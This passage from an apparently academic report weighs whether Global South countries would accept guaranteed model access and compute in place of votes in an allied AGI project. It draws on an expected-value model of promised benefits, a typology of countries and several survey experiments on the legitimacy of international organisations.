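The complaint about equal standing applies even if nothing goes wrong. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that people now present AI governance as a predetermined choice, which pushes the Global Majority to align with powerful blocs when it could be shaping its own future. A generous project could cause the same offence, because its recipients would still be living under rules that others had written, even if the benefits arrived on time for decades.

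Exclusion isn't always an insult, though. Few Kenyans can feel slighted by having no vote in Japan's parliament, because it doesn't claim to govern Kenya. The complaint grows stronger as the project claims more authority, and is strongest where the project forbids countries to train their own frontier models.

A seat can also be insulting if it is obviously for show. And it is unclear whether seats should express the equality of countries or of people. If each country had one vote, each citizen of Tuvalu would have more than 100,000 times the weight of each citizen of India, but if votes were allocated by population, Tuvalu would have almost no influence. The argument from equal standing gives outsiders a strong claim to some say over rules that bind them, but it does not settle how many votes they should have, or whether a minor vote over everything is the right kind of say.

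### What a promise is worth

Part of the disagreement is about how long benefits would last. Suppose a benefit is worth B if it continues and nothing if it stops, and it continues with probability p. A government that cares only about what it can expect to receive should value the promise at pB. A vote, a contract and local ownership can then be compared by how much each raises p.

In this example with invented numbers, a project offers a country access to its models, worth $100 million over ten years, at the founders' discretion. The country thinks the access has a 60% chance of lasting, so it values the promise at $60 million. Even a benefit with a 95% chance of surviving each year has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A minor vote brings early warning of trouble and a chance to lobby other members, which raises the chance that access lasts to 62%. A contract that an independent court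 can enforce raises it to 80%.

Local ownership changes B as well as p. Suppose the country runs open models in its own computing centre. Foreigners would find them hard to switch off, so p is 90%, but the models are weaker than the project's best and provide only half the benefit.

Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawal can also leave a country worse off than if it had never relied on the model. If that further loss is L, the promise is worth pB − (1 − p)L. The table uses assumed values for L of $50 million for the project's models and $25 million for the smaller local system.

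| Arrangement | B ($ million) | p | pB ($ million) | pB − (1 − p)L ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access at the founders' discretion | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| The same access with a minor vote | 100 | 62% | 62 | 43 |
| The same access with a binding contract | 100 | 80% | 80 | 70 |
| Local ownership of a weaker system | 50 | 90% | 45 | 42.5 |

On these numbers, the contract is clearly the best option, and the minor vote adds very little. Ownership has the lowest pB, but it ranks above access at the founders' discretion once the damage from withdrawal is included. If L is $50 million, the founders' offer would be worse than no offer if p fell below a third.

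If the local system provided $90 million of benefit, ownership would move narrowly ahead of the contract on pB. The contract's 80% chance depends on who can amend it. In MacAskill's draft the members can amend the treaty, so a recipient might put the chance nearer 65%. Requiring the recipients' consent to change the guarantees might restore most of the difference. In that case a vote would be worth much more than two percentage points, because it would protect the contract.

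The arithmetic can also help interpret a government's choices. Suppose a country with access at the founders' discretion gives up a tenth of it in return for the minor vote. This leaves it with $90 million of access, so on pB alone the exchange is worthwhile only if the vote raises p from 60% to about 67%. If its officials accept even though they think the vote will have no such effect, they must want the vote for some other reason.

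The seat-only offer from the running example is the extreme case. It includes no guaranteed access, so there is no B to protect and the formula gives the offer a value of zero. This is partly a fault in the formula, which treats B as fixed even though a country on the board might persuade the other members to offer it something. But a government might want the seat even if it expected to persuade nobody.

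One reason a country might want a vote as well as benefits is status, meaning how highly other states rank it. If Kenya had a seat and its neighbours did not, Kenya would stand higher in the region. Another reason is recognition, which is knowing that others see its agreement as necessary. All countries can have recognition at once, unlike status. A third is self-rule, the freedom to make its own decisions, including poor ones. A country might choose a weaker model for its schools because its own teachers could inspect and change it, and that choice would not mean it had miscalculated the benefits.

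Putting a price on these goods and adding them to the total would work tolerably well for status but badly for recognition, because offering a government a choice between respect and compute already shows that the founders don't respect it. Even a complete total would measure only how well the project serves the country's interests, not whether anyone believes the project has the right to set the rules.

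### Capability before seats

Cai and Guan seem firmly in favour of benefits. They write that the anchor of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". They point out that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories, and say that real inclusion would enable those countries to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and obtain computing power.

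Their argument begins with the unequal resources countries have for AI. The United States has more than 4,400 data centres, while Africa has about 260. American firms attracted $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025. Many Southern countries also have to adapt to rules from Europe, the United States and China, often before they have regulators to apply them. Rwanda is an example of good policy limited by a lack of infrastructure. In 2023 it became the first African country with a dedicated AI policy, but it has about three data centres and only 32% of its people are online.

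Not all countries face these problems in the same way, so Cai and Guan sort countries into four types by what each can do and what it wants from governance.

| Type | Examples | Usual strategy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana and most other African Union members | Treat AI as a tool for farming, health, education and public services | Strategies that nobody has the money, staff or compute to carry out |
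| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam | Use flexible regional guidelines as a buffer between the big powers | Guidelines that bind nobody, and weaker members that cannot apply them |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Build national capacity and promote rules of their own | National ambitions that conflict with speaking for the South |
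| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean states and some smaller Latin American countries | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Dependence on outsiders for technology, money and rules at once |

The types are rough. Uruguay is in the external-embedding group, which is supposed to have the weakest capability, yet in Cai and Guan's own data it ranks above South Africa and Mexico, both in the sovereignty-shaping group, for government AI readiness. Size and diplomatic weight seem to explain some of the sorting that capability is meant to explain. Cai and Guan acknowledge that the sorting involves judgement and that a country may fit different types on different issues.

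Even so, the typology suggests that countries would react differently to the same offer from an AGI project. A development-first government might well prefer guaranteed access to the models over a minor vote, provided that its clinics could use them. India would probably resent the access if it came with a ban on training its own frontier models. Rule-balancing countries might dislike any offer that forced them to give up Chinese suppliers. Small island states might be better served if a regional body received either the vote or the compute.

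Cai and Guan's remedies go well beyond providing access. They want each region to have at least one shared computing centre, with at least 10,000 high-end chips and cheap computing time for the least developed countries. Each of those countries should also have three to five certified technical regulators within three years. They want contracts with foreign suppliers to include "non-lock-in" clauses, which cover moving data elsewhere, training local engineers, and handing over maintenance. These clauses would mainly reduce L in the earlier arithmetic. A supplier could still leave, but its departure would do less harm.

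The capabilities on this list are also forms of control. A ministry that can test a model and reject it has more power over the supplier than one that only receives it. Cai and Guan also want developing countries to take part in evaluating models, setting technical standards and writing the rules on finance, and they object to inviting the South to carry out rules that others have designed. Their main complaint is that developing countries are given seats without the means to use them. This gives little support to the benefit-only offer, which would provide access and compute but no part in making the rules.

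Cai is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and deputy director of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The centre opened at the World AI Conference in July 2025 with strong support from the city government, and describes its approach as "rooted in Chinese practices". Guan is a doctoral candidate at the university. They published the report in July 2026 for a forum at that year's conference.

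The setting matters because China is a large supplier of what Cai and Guan recommend. They list Huawei's and Alibaba's cloud services and the open models DeepSeek and Qwen among the channels of Chinese influence. They describe Chinese initiatives warmly, and an argument that puts benefits above representation suits a country that can provide many of those benefits. But they also warn of technological dependence on China and apply the non-lock-in clauses to Chinese projects by name. Those clauses would let regulators in the host country audit a supplier's model weights and the origins of its training data, which many Chinese firms would find as unwelcome as American firms would.

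### Owning the machines

A stronger argument, from South Africa, is that access is not enough while somebody else owns the equipment, even if it comes with training and good contracts. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), which calls itself an independent public policy think tank, published it as an opinion piece in 2026, noting that the views are not necessarily its own. A version also ran in the newspaper *Business Day*.

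SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* argues that "whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else". A state can pass data protection laws and publish an AI strategy while foreign companies control the infrastructure, the models and the standards. Such a state is formally sovereign, but the paper calls its sovereignty "rented". On this account, real sovereignty is a state's capacity to choose its dependencies instead of having others impose them.

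The evidence is mostly about how concentrated computing capacity is. The United States and China host roughly 86% of the world's data centre capacity. Africa hosts about 1%, and much of that is for running models rather than training them. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which calls for wider access to compute, and 29 founded a Chinese-initiated AI organisation in July, but neither step added any chip factories or power supply, so the concentration is unchanged.

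Open models only partly help. Nobody in Washington can switch off weights that a government has already downloaded, which is one reason Malaysia built its national programme on DeepSeek. But the models carry the assumptions of the places where they were trained, Chinese firms have begun to withhold their best systems, and a downloaded model still needs chips. A local company that runs the chips may still not be very independent. Cassava Technologies' "AI factory", for example, uses hardware from Nvidia, which is also a Cassava shareholder.

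SAIIA's article proposes pooling resources. African countries would share regional computing centres and support small open models. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, would bargain collectively for chips and use its development bank to fund shared compute. This would suit South Africa particularly well, since the article describes it as the bloc's most vocal advocate of inclusive governance and the member with the least compute.

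Ownership brings power, but the claim that only owners get to make the rules is too strong. The European Union produces few of the leading models, yet foreign companies follow its rules because they want to sell there. The US government restricts exports of chips that private firms own. Kenya, one of the article's own examples, suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. The article treats this as a sign of weak infrastructure, which it is, but it also shows that a government can stop a very large project through its authority over the site and the electricity.

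Other writers on sovereignty put more weight on law and on the freedom to change suppliers. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) calls infrastructure without law "a foundation without walls". Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, treats sovereignty as a strategic capacity with the three pillars named in the title, which do not include ownership. South Africa's own draft AI policy failed in a way that more data centres would not have prevented. The communications minister withdrew it in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references were found to have been fabricated by an AI tool, which a competent official would have discovered by spending an afternoon checking them.

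SAIIA's article also uses "authority" to mean the ability to set terms, which is different from legitimacy. A project that owned all the machines would have enormous authority in this sense, but people elsewhere might reject its right to set terms for them. The article's complaint about "tech colonialism" is a rejection of this kind.

Both positions create a difficulty for MacAskill's design because it bans selling frontier chips to non-members. The regional centres that Cai and Guan propose would need such chips, and so would most serious attempts at the shared ownership that SAIIA's article recommends. Malawi could receive its share of the project's profits every year and still be unable to buy these chips.

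## Experiments on procedure and results in international organisations

Whether people would accept benefits in place of a vote depends partly on what they care about, which surveys can measure. Some earlier survey evidence favours benefits. The political scientist Martin Edwards found that people's views of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization depended mainly on how they thought these bodies affected their own country's economy. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) cite this finding but warn that ordinary surveys make it hard to tell cause from effect. For example, a Zambian may blame the IMF for a weak economy because they already distrust it, or both the blame and the distrust may reflect how far they trust governments in general.

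A survey experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning what each person is told. In a vignette experiment, researchers show some respondents a short description of an organisation, called a vignette, and then ask for their opinion of it. A control group answers the same question without the description. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in income, politics and prior trust. If their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the description.

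Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg ran an experiment of this kind between September and November 2016. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Each person outside the control group read one sentence about an organisation and then said how much confidence they had in it, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). They did this in turn for the IMF, the UN in its work on military conflict, the UN in its work on climate change, and a regional organisation. The regional organisation was the European Union for Germans, the African Union for South Africans, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations for Filipinos and the North American Free Trade Agreement for Americans.

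Dellmuth and colleagues use confidence to measure legitimacy because it means general faith in an institution, beyond satisfaction with its latest results, and does not imply democracy, effectiveness or fairness. This is a reasonable and common choice. But people can have confidence in an organisation without thinking it has any right to make rules for them, as many do with a foreign engineering company.

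### Six statements

Dellmuth and colleagues distinguish democratic, technocratic and fairness qualities in both an organisation's procedure and its performance. Earlier researchers had tended to equate good procedure with democracy and good performance with effectiveness. In the new scheme, reaching decisions efficiently is a technocratic quality of procedure, and making countries more democratic is a democratic quality of performance. The researchers wrote one favourable sentence for each of the six combinations.

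The table gives the effect of each sentence on confidence in the three global organisations, as reported in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect, meaning chance alone would produce one this large less than 5% of the time.

| Statement about the organisation | Quality | All three | IMF | UN, conflict | UN, climate |
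|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds its meetings in public | Democratic procedure | 0.43* | 0.53* | 0.35* | 0.07 |
| It responds on time | Technocratic procedure | 0.46* | 0.46* | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| All countries have an equal say | Fair procedure | 0.26* | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| It strengthens democracy in affected countries | Democratic performance | 0.53* | 0.58* | 0.47* | 0.22 |
| Its actions are effective | Technocratic performance | 0.37* | 0.38* | 0.23 | 0.16 |
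| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Fair performance | 0.38* | 0.34* | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The three statements about procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average, and the three about performance by 0.43. The effects are somewhat smaller when the regional bodies are included. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports effects of 0.241 to 0.419 across all seven organisations, and all six are still significant. The largest effect is about the same as the gap in confidence between the UN's climate work and the IMF among people who read no statement.

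Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to trace legitimacy to procedure alone or to performance alone. The similar averages fit that conclusion, but they also fit the possibility that any good news about an organisation slightly raises people's opinion of it. The control group read nothing, so the experiment did not compare praise for fairness with praise for something irrelevant, such as an attractive headquarters. The researchers reply that a general effect of praise would have appeared for every organisation, and it did not. That is a fair point, though praise might also have less effect when people already have firm views about an organisation.

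### An equal say or equal benefits

Most of the six statements have little to do with the choice between representation and delivered benefits. Public meetings and quick responses concern how an organisation handles its decisions, which Schmidt would call throughput, and an organisation can be effective without benefiting anyone in particular. The two statements about fairness are the most relevant, because one concerns who takes part in decisions and the other concerns who benefits from them.

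The statement about equal benefits had a larger effect than the one about an equal say, 0.38 against 0.26, but the experiment was too small to show that people care more about benefits. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range for the true difference from 0.07 points in favour of an equal say to 0.32 in favour of equal benefits. The researchers would have needed about five times as many respondents to have a good chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. For the IMF, the only organisation with far-reaching financial power over poorer countries, equal benefits had a significant effect and an equal say did not, but the two estimates, 0.20 and 0.34, are close enough for chance to explain the gap.

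Respondents may also have found the equal-say statement hard to believe. The IMF weights votes by financial contribution, and five countries can veto UN Security Council decisions. Respondents who knew this would have had good reason to ignore the statement. Equal benefits from military intervention are not very plausible either, but fewer respondents would know a specific fact that contradicts that claim.

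Both statements are much more generous than any published design for an AGI project. An equal say for all countries would give Malawi the same vote as the United States, far more than the seat-only offer, and equal benefits for everyone would go well beyond the benefit-only offer. If an equal say at the IMF raises confidence by only about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, a minor vote would presumably raise it less, unless people care more about having a seat at all than about how many votes it carries. The experiment does not show which matters more, because neither statement mentioned the respondent's own country.

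### Weaker results in each country

The experiment's two Global South countries, the Philippines and South Africa, provide little support for the overall result. Dellmuth and Tallberg found no significant effect of any statement in South Africa, although confidence generally moved in the expected direction. In the Philippines it generally moved the other way, and the one significant effect was that Filipinos who read that the organisations were effective had less confidence in them than those who read nothing. Germans hardly reacted, while Americans had significantly more confidence after reading that the organisations responded on time or benefited everyone equally.

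Dellmuth and Tallberg suggest that Filipinos already expect a lot of international organisations and may find modest praise disappointing. Average confidence in the control group was 6.2 in the Philippines, compared with 4.8 in South Africa, 3.9 in Germany and 3.6 in the United States. The explanation is possible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result, and 24 tests (six statements in four countries) would produce about one significant effect by chance. The gap between Filipinos and Americans is about six times the largest effect of any statement, so people's country predicted their confidence far better than anything the researchers told them.

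It is also unclear how such weak national results combine to produce six clearly positive ones. The make-up of the control group may partly explain this. Germans supplied 47% of its ratings (1,441 of 3,089) but were only 28% of the people interviewed. Because Germans have little confidence in these organisations, a heavily German control group would have a low average, making every statement appear to raise confidence. If the other groups had the same mix of countries as the whole survey, this imbalance would account for about 0.16 points of each combined effect. The survey weights may correct for it, but Dellmuth and Tallberg describe no separate adjustment for country. They also report eight imbalances in 60 checks of the random assignment, where chance would produce about three, and judge these too few to matter. The control group's make-up should not affect the comparison between an equal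 say and equal benefits, since both are measured against the same control group.

The South African control group may also well have been too small to show an effect of a third of a point. It gave 539 ratings, and since each person rated up to four organisations, these could have come from as few as 135 people.

The samples also left out most of the people an AGI project's clinics and farming services would serve. Just over 40% of Filipinos and just over half of South Africans were online at the time, and everyone outside Germany answered in English. YouGov tried to match each country's population by age, education, gender and party, but an online English speaker in Johannesburg is still a poor stand-in for a Xhosa-speaking farmer with no internet connection. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that more educated respondents reacted no differently from others, which is mildly reassuring, but they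 could only compare people already in the sample.

### Why the organisation matters

Five of the six statements significantly raised confidence in the IMF, two raised it for the UN's work on conflict, and none did for the UN's work on climate or for any regional body. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because each IMF comparison included nearly 1,700 ratings and each UN comparison about 1,300. The regional comparisons were smaller still, with one country for each organisation.

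Dellmuth and colleagues offer several other explanations. People may hold powerful organisations to higher standards, and the IMF has more authority over its members than the UN climate convention. People may also trust an organisation because of its purpose, so that those who want action on climate change support the convention however it works. Dellmuth (2019), in *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, similarly attributes trust in climate institutions to people's political beliefs rather than to how the institutions work. This goes a little too far, since all six estimates for climate were positive and the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. New information may also change opinions less when people already know an organisation well. More people know the UN than the IMF, and the survey took place less than a year after governments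 signed the Paris climate agreement.

On most of these explanations, an AGI project would be more like the IMF than the climate convention. It would have great power, its purpose would be controversial, and at first hardly anyone would know how it worked. So what people heard about its rules and benefits might affect their opinions more than in most of these comparisons. The effect might fade as people became familiar with the project and formed firmer views. Some evidence also suggests that people would judge a new organisation partly by their existing views of international organisations. Koru and Mutz surveyed the same Americans five times and found that their opinions of international organisations were stable and seldom distinguished one from another. *Public opinion and international organizations*, a review of the field by Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), describes a further experiment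 from that study, in which Republicans judged invented organisations more liberal when the researchers called them international instead of national.

### Do good results reduce the demand for a say?

The 2016 experiment could not show whether benefits can replace representation, because no participant read two statements about the same organisation together. To test this, researchers need some participants to hear about both. Suppose people who know nothing about an AGI project rate it 4 out of 10 on average. Hearing that their country has a vote raises the average to 5, and hearing instead that their country has guaranteed access to the models raises it to 6. If the two effects are independent, hearing both should raise it to 7. If the average rises only to 6.2, the vote adds little once access is guaranteed, so benefits largely replace it. If it rises to 8, the vote and guaranteed access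 each increase the other's effect.

Three survey experiments in Germany and Britain, with samples of 3,000, tested this kind of replacement using agreements on air pollution that crosses European borders. The researchers varied how countries would reach and carry out an agreement, as well as its results, including how far it would cut pollution, what it would cost, and how the gains would compare between countries. Both process and results affected how much people supported cooperation.

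Whether people expected good or bad results hardly changed how they evaluated the process, but a poor process made them less tolerant of poor results. This is some of the most relevant evidence against relying on benefits alone. Founders who gave outsiders generous access but no say might keep their support while the models worked well, but could expect less patience if the promised compute arrived two years late.

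The parallel is loose, however. Germans and Britons were evaluating agreements that their own governments would help to negotiate, so a good process did not involve giving a voice to a country that would otherwise have had none. The benefits were also modest. A comfortable household in Leeds may not accept somewhat cleaner air in place of a fair process, but someone who lives a day's walk from a doctor might still accept a reliable diagnostic service in place of one. The researchers measured support, which they consider narrower than legitimacy. In one of the experiments, they gave the results as precise figures but described the process in words, so it is unwise to rank the two by the size of their effects.

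### Organisations with extensive power

An AGI project would claim much more authority than an air pollution agreement, especially if it forbade other countries to train frontier models. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, tested the effect of such power with a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented alternatives whose features vary at random. In May 2019, about 2,000 Germans and 2,000 Americans each saw four pairs of imaginary organisations. For each pair, they chose the one they preferred and rated their confidence in both from 1 to 9. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised or lowered confidence, averaged over the others.

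| Change in the organisation's description | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Power over members: from limited to extensive | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Information about decisions: from confidential to public | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Who has a say: from only powerful countries to citizens | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Who benefits: from some countries more than others to all equally | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Important problems solved: from few to most | +0.29 | +0.39 |

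Extensive power lowered confidence, but by less than any of the listed improvements in procedure or results raised it. Moving from limited power to "some" power made no difference. If the effects are additive, an organisation with extensive power that benefited all countries equally would earn slightly more confidence than one with limited power that favoured some countries.

Participation had the largest effect in the table, and Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that procedure seems particularly important. This result should be applied to an AGI project with care, because the experiment compared a say for powerful countries alone with a say for citizens, whereas a board seat would give a say to one more government. The effect sizes also depend on how different the alternatives were. Moving from great-power control to citizen participation is a very large change, but an organisation that benefits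 "some countries more than others" may still benefit everyone a good deal. Benefits might well have had the largest effect if the alternative had been harsher, such as an organisation that made poor countries poorer.

An organisation's purpose also affected confidence in it. Compared with an organisation that worked for peace and security, Germans had 0.27 points less confidence in one that promoted public health and 0.40 points less in one that promoted free trade. Americans had 0.31 points less confidence in one that fought climate change, mostly because of Republicans. Presenting an AGI project as a health programme might therefore not make it more popular, at least in Germany.

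Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted average confidence of about 4.2 in Germany and 4.3 in the United States for an organisation with all the unpopular features, and 5.9 and 6 for one with all the popular features. MacAskill's design has several of the unpopular features, including extensive power and a majority of votes for the most powerful member. But both countries in the experiment are founders in that design, so Germans and Americans who disliked it would be objecting to their own governments' privileges, whereas people in Kenya or Indonesia would be objecting to being shut out. The experiment's main analysis also covers only people who passed an attention check (66% of Americans and 54% of Germans), though including the rest changed the results only slightly.

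Other evidence makes the effect of power less certain. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May...*, described four versions of a climate agreement to 1,600 Germans and 1,600 Americans. Countries would decide either by consensus or by majority vote, and decisions would either apply automatically at home or need approval from the national legislature. Majority voting and automatic application give the international body more authority, and respondents understood that they would reduce their own country's control. Yet on average, neither change significantly affected how legitimate respondents considered the arrangement. Respondents interested in international politics considered it more legitimate when the body had more authority.

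The difference between the two studies may come from the wording, since "extensive power over member countries" sounds threatening, while majority voting sounds like ordinary democracy. It may also come from the subject, since people who want action on climate change have a reason to want an organisation strong enough to take it. The founders of an AGI project could present a ban on rival frontier training as a shared safety rule, but their critics would describe it as control over other countries' technology. Anderson and colleagues tested neither a ban nor an organisation that some countries could not join, so their result is weak evidence that outsiders would accept either calmly.

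### Great powers and one's own country

In survey experiments in France and Brazil, a large country of the Global South, Arias and Hulvey (2025) tested how people react when a great power holds leading positions in the United Nations. Chinese leadership reduced the UN's perceived legitimacy in both countries, even though Brazilians are friendlier to China than the French are. American leadership had a weaker negative effect. In their 2025 review, Dellmuth and Tallberg interpret this as a sign that organisations lose legitimacy when a great power appears to have captured them. A project in which the United States held 52% of the votes would invite suspicion of capture, although American control might reduce its legitimacy in Brazil less than Chinese control would.

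Research is less clear about the effect of giving people's own country more influence than about the effect of giving a great power less. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that special privileges for major powers reduce an organisation's support in other countries, but they describe the effects of a country's own influence on its public's support as complex. This is a problem for the seat-only offer, because if people resent American control, a minor vote for Brazil would do nothing about it.

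In the same review, Dellmuth and Tallberg call for more research outside the West. Most of the experiments described here took place in Germany, the United States or Britain, and the 2016 study appears to be the only one to compare an equal say with equal benefits in the Global South. Its only significant result there was a negative effect in the Philippines.

### From a survey answer to acceptance

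Respondents in these experiments had nothing at stake in their answers. A German who rated the IMF 5 out of 10 instead of 4 was not giving up a job or a national AI programme. Dellmuth and colleagues defend the method by citing evidence that survey experiments predict real behaviour well. That evidence comes from Swiss communities that used to vote on whether to grant their foreign neighbours citizenship. Those voters knew what they were deciding and had often decided it before, but nobody has experience judging an organisation that controls AGI.

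The researchers also think their experiment understates the effects of procedure and performance. Respondents read a single sentence, while people learn about real institutions over years. The statements also contained good news, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. Both points are plausible. But respondents gave their ratings almost immediately after reading the sentence, and some of the effect might have faded by the following week. In real politics, they would also hear from the organisation's opponents.

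Legitimacy differs from approval in that people will go along with a decision they dislike, which is the hardest thing to measure this way. None of these experiments put respondents in that position, but researchers could do so by telling some Kenyans that the project had refused their country permission to train a model, and then asking whether Kenya should comply. By varying whether Kenya had a vote and whether it was guaranteed access to the project's models, they could see which made people more willing to accept the refusal.

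## What publics in the Global South say about AI rules, world institutions and foreign transfers

No pollster seems to have asked people in the Global South whether they would accept an allied AGI project. Researchers have asked them about related matters, including how the world should regulate AI, whether there should be a world government, and on what terms a developing country should accept foreign money. Thousands of Indians, Brazilians, South Africans and Kenyans answered, so this evidence relies less on answers from Germans and Americans than the experiments on existing international organisations do.

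### International rules for AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the results of a conjoint experiment that the survey company Dynata ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in Brazil, India and South Africa. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

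Across the whole sample, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. The other two features each made a difference of only about three points. The table shows what people in each country preferred and how strongly they agreed on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI needs regulation.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national | AI needs regulation (1–7) |
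|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International | 5.28 |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International | 4.77 |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International | 5.07 |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National | 5.59 |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International | 5.30 |
| Britain | Safety | Governments | International | 5.54 |
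| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference | 5.40 |

Brazilians, Indians and South Africans therefore do not insist on national control of AI for its own sake, which removes one possible obstacle to an international project. But rules "at the international level" could come from a treaty that every country negotiates or from a group of nine rich ones. The proposals did not specify who would vote on the rules or whether the respondent's own country would take part. Most respondents probably assumed that it would, so their preference for international rules over national ones does not mean they have agreed to live under rules made in Washington.

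Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less supportive of international rules because their countries lead in AI and have more to lose by sharing authority. That is plausible, and it would mean that people elsewhere support international rules partly because they expect to gain influence from them. An allied project that gave them no influence would then get little support from this preference. But seven countries are too few to test the idea properly.

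Brazilians' slight preference for firms is more surprising. To explain it, Lundgren and Tallberg cite earlier research in which people turned to non-state bodies when they thought the state was poorly equipped for the job. They offer the same explanation for South Africa, although South Africans had no significant preference either way. Whatever the reason, Brazilians might not much mind a company running an AGI project.

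The Indian and South African results are less precise than the sample sizes suggest. Only 5% of the Indian respondents and 4% of the South Africans had little education, so Dynata gave some people about 16 or 17 times the weight of an average respondent to match the population. By a standard approximation, each weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 300 people. Without the weights, Indians significantly preferred government authorities to firms, and their weak preference for safety became clearer. The finding of "no clear preference" in India may therefore mean only that the weighted sample was too small to detect one.

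More than half of the Indian respondents (53%) also failed an attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about their news habits and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". The check was demanding, and limiting the analysis to people who passed it made little difference to the results.

### Who takes part and who leads

An earlier experiment addressed representation more directly. Between June and August 2024, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China about international agreements on AI. They varied how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160) and who would lead the drafting (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together). They also varied how strict enforcement would be and which risk the agreement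 would cover.

Broad participation had the strongest support in the combined sample. Gallego and colleagues also report that people across the countries preferred UN leadership. If that holds within India, Indians would rather the UN draft the agreement than their own government draft it with Brazil. People with this preference care more about everyone having a place than about their own country being in charge.

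The results are available as slides, and Gallego and colleagues do not seem to have published a full version. The slides plot the Indian estimates without printing their values. The chart's scale is marked from 45% to 54%, so no single feature can have shifted Indians' choices by as much as 15 percentage points. A related conference paper, Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation*, is about what makes people support regulation in areas such as privacy, misinformation and jobs.

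The smallest agreement in the experiment had 40 members, whereas MacAskill's design has nine founding countries. If support keeps falling as membership shrinks, a project that small would do badly. But the slides also suggest that people may favour broad agreements because they expect these to work better, rather than for fairness. In that case, a small project that could enforce its rules everywhere might satisfy them.

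The founders could also claim broad participation if 150 countries signed up to get good standing and a share of the profits. In the experiment, participation meant taking part in an agreement, and respondents had no reason to distinguish countries that would help make decisions from those that would only comply.

### A world government

An experiment on a more ambitious institution, a world government, separates representation from purpose more clearly. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people online between 2018 and 2021 in 17 countries, including Argentina, Colombia, Egypt, India, Indonesia and Kenya. They randomly assigned each person one description of a world government and asked whether that person supported it.

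One version gave no details. A democratic version would represent people worldwide "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third would deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Another combined the democratic and global-issues versions. Ghassim and Pauli connect the democratic version with Scharpf's input legitimacy and the focus on global issues with output legitimacy.

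| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |

With countries weighted equally, the democratic description raised support by 19 points and the focus on global issues raised it by 18. If the two effects were independent, support for the combined version should have reached 85%, but it reached only 69%, so once people had heard one description, the other added very little. On its face, this suggests that representation and a good purpose can substitute for each other. In the European experiments on air pollution, by contrast, good results hardly changed how people judged the process.

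There are simpler explanations. "World government" sounds alarming, and perhaps any sensible detail reassures people about equally well. Some people may oppose a world government however it is described, which would have limited how far support could rise. The version about global issues also promised to leave national governments in control of other matters, which is more a limit on power than a benefit. Dealing with world poverty is a task for the institution, whereas guaranteed compute would go to a particular country.

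About 72% of people in countries with an average income below $20,000 supported the combined version, compared with 66% in richer ones. Support also tended to be higher in more populous, less powerful and less free countries. These groups overlap a good deal, and with only 17 countries it is hard to say which characteristic matters.

The democratic version divided rich and poor countries more than the focus on global issues did. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in rich countries may fear that a world parliament would redistribute their wealth. If people in poor countries hope for that redistribution, they want votes at least partly for the benefits votes could bring. They would have less reason to want a minor vote in an AGI project, because such a vote could not bring about redistribution.

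The experiment also offered a voice to people rather than to their governments. An Egyptian who cannot freely choose a government at home might want to elect a world parliament but not care whether an Egyptian official sits on the board of an AGI project. The high support in less free countries is therefore weak evidence that people there would support the seat-only offer.

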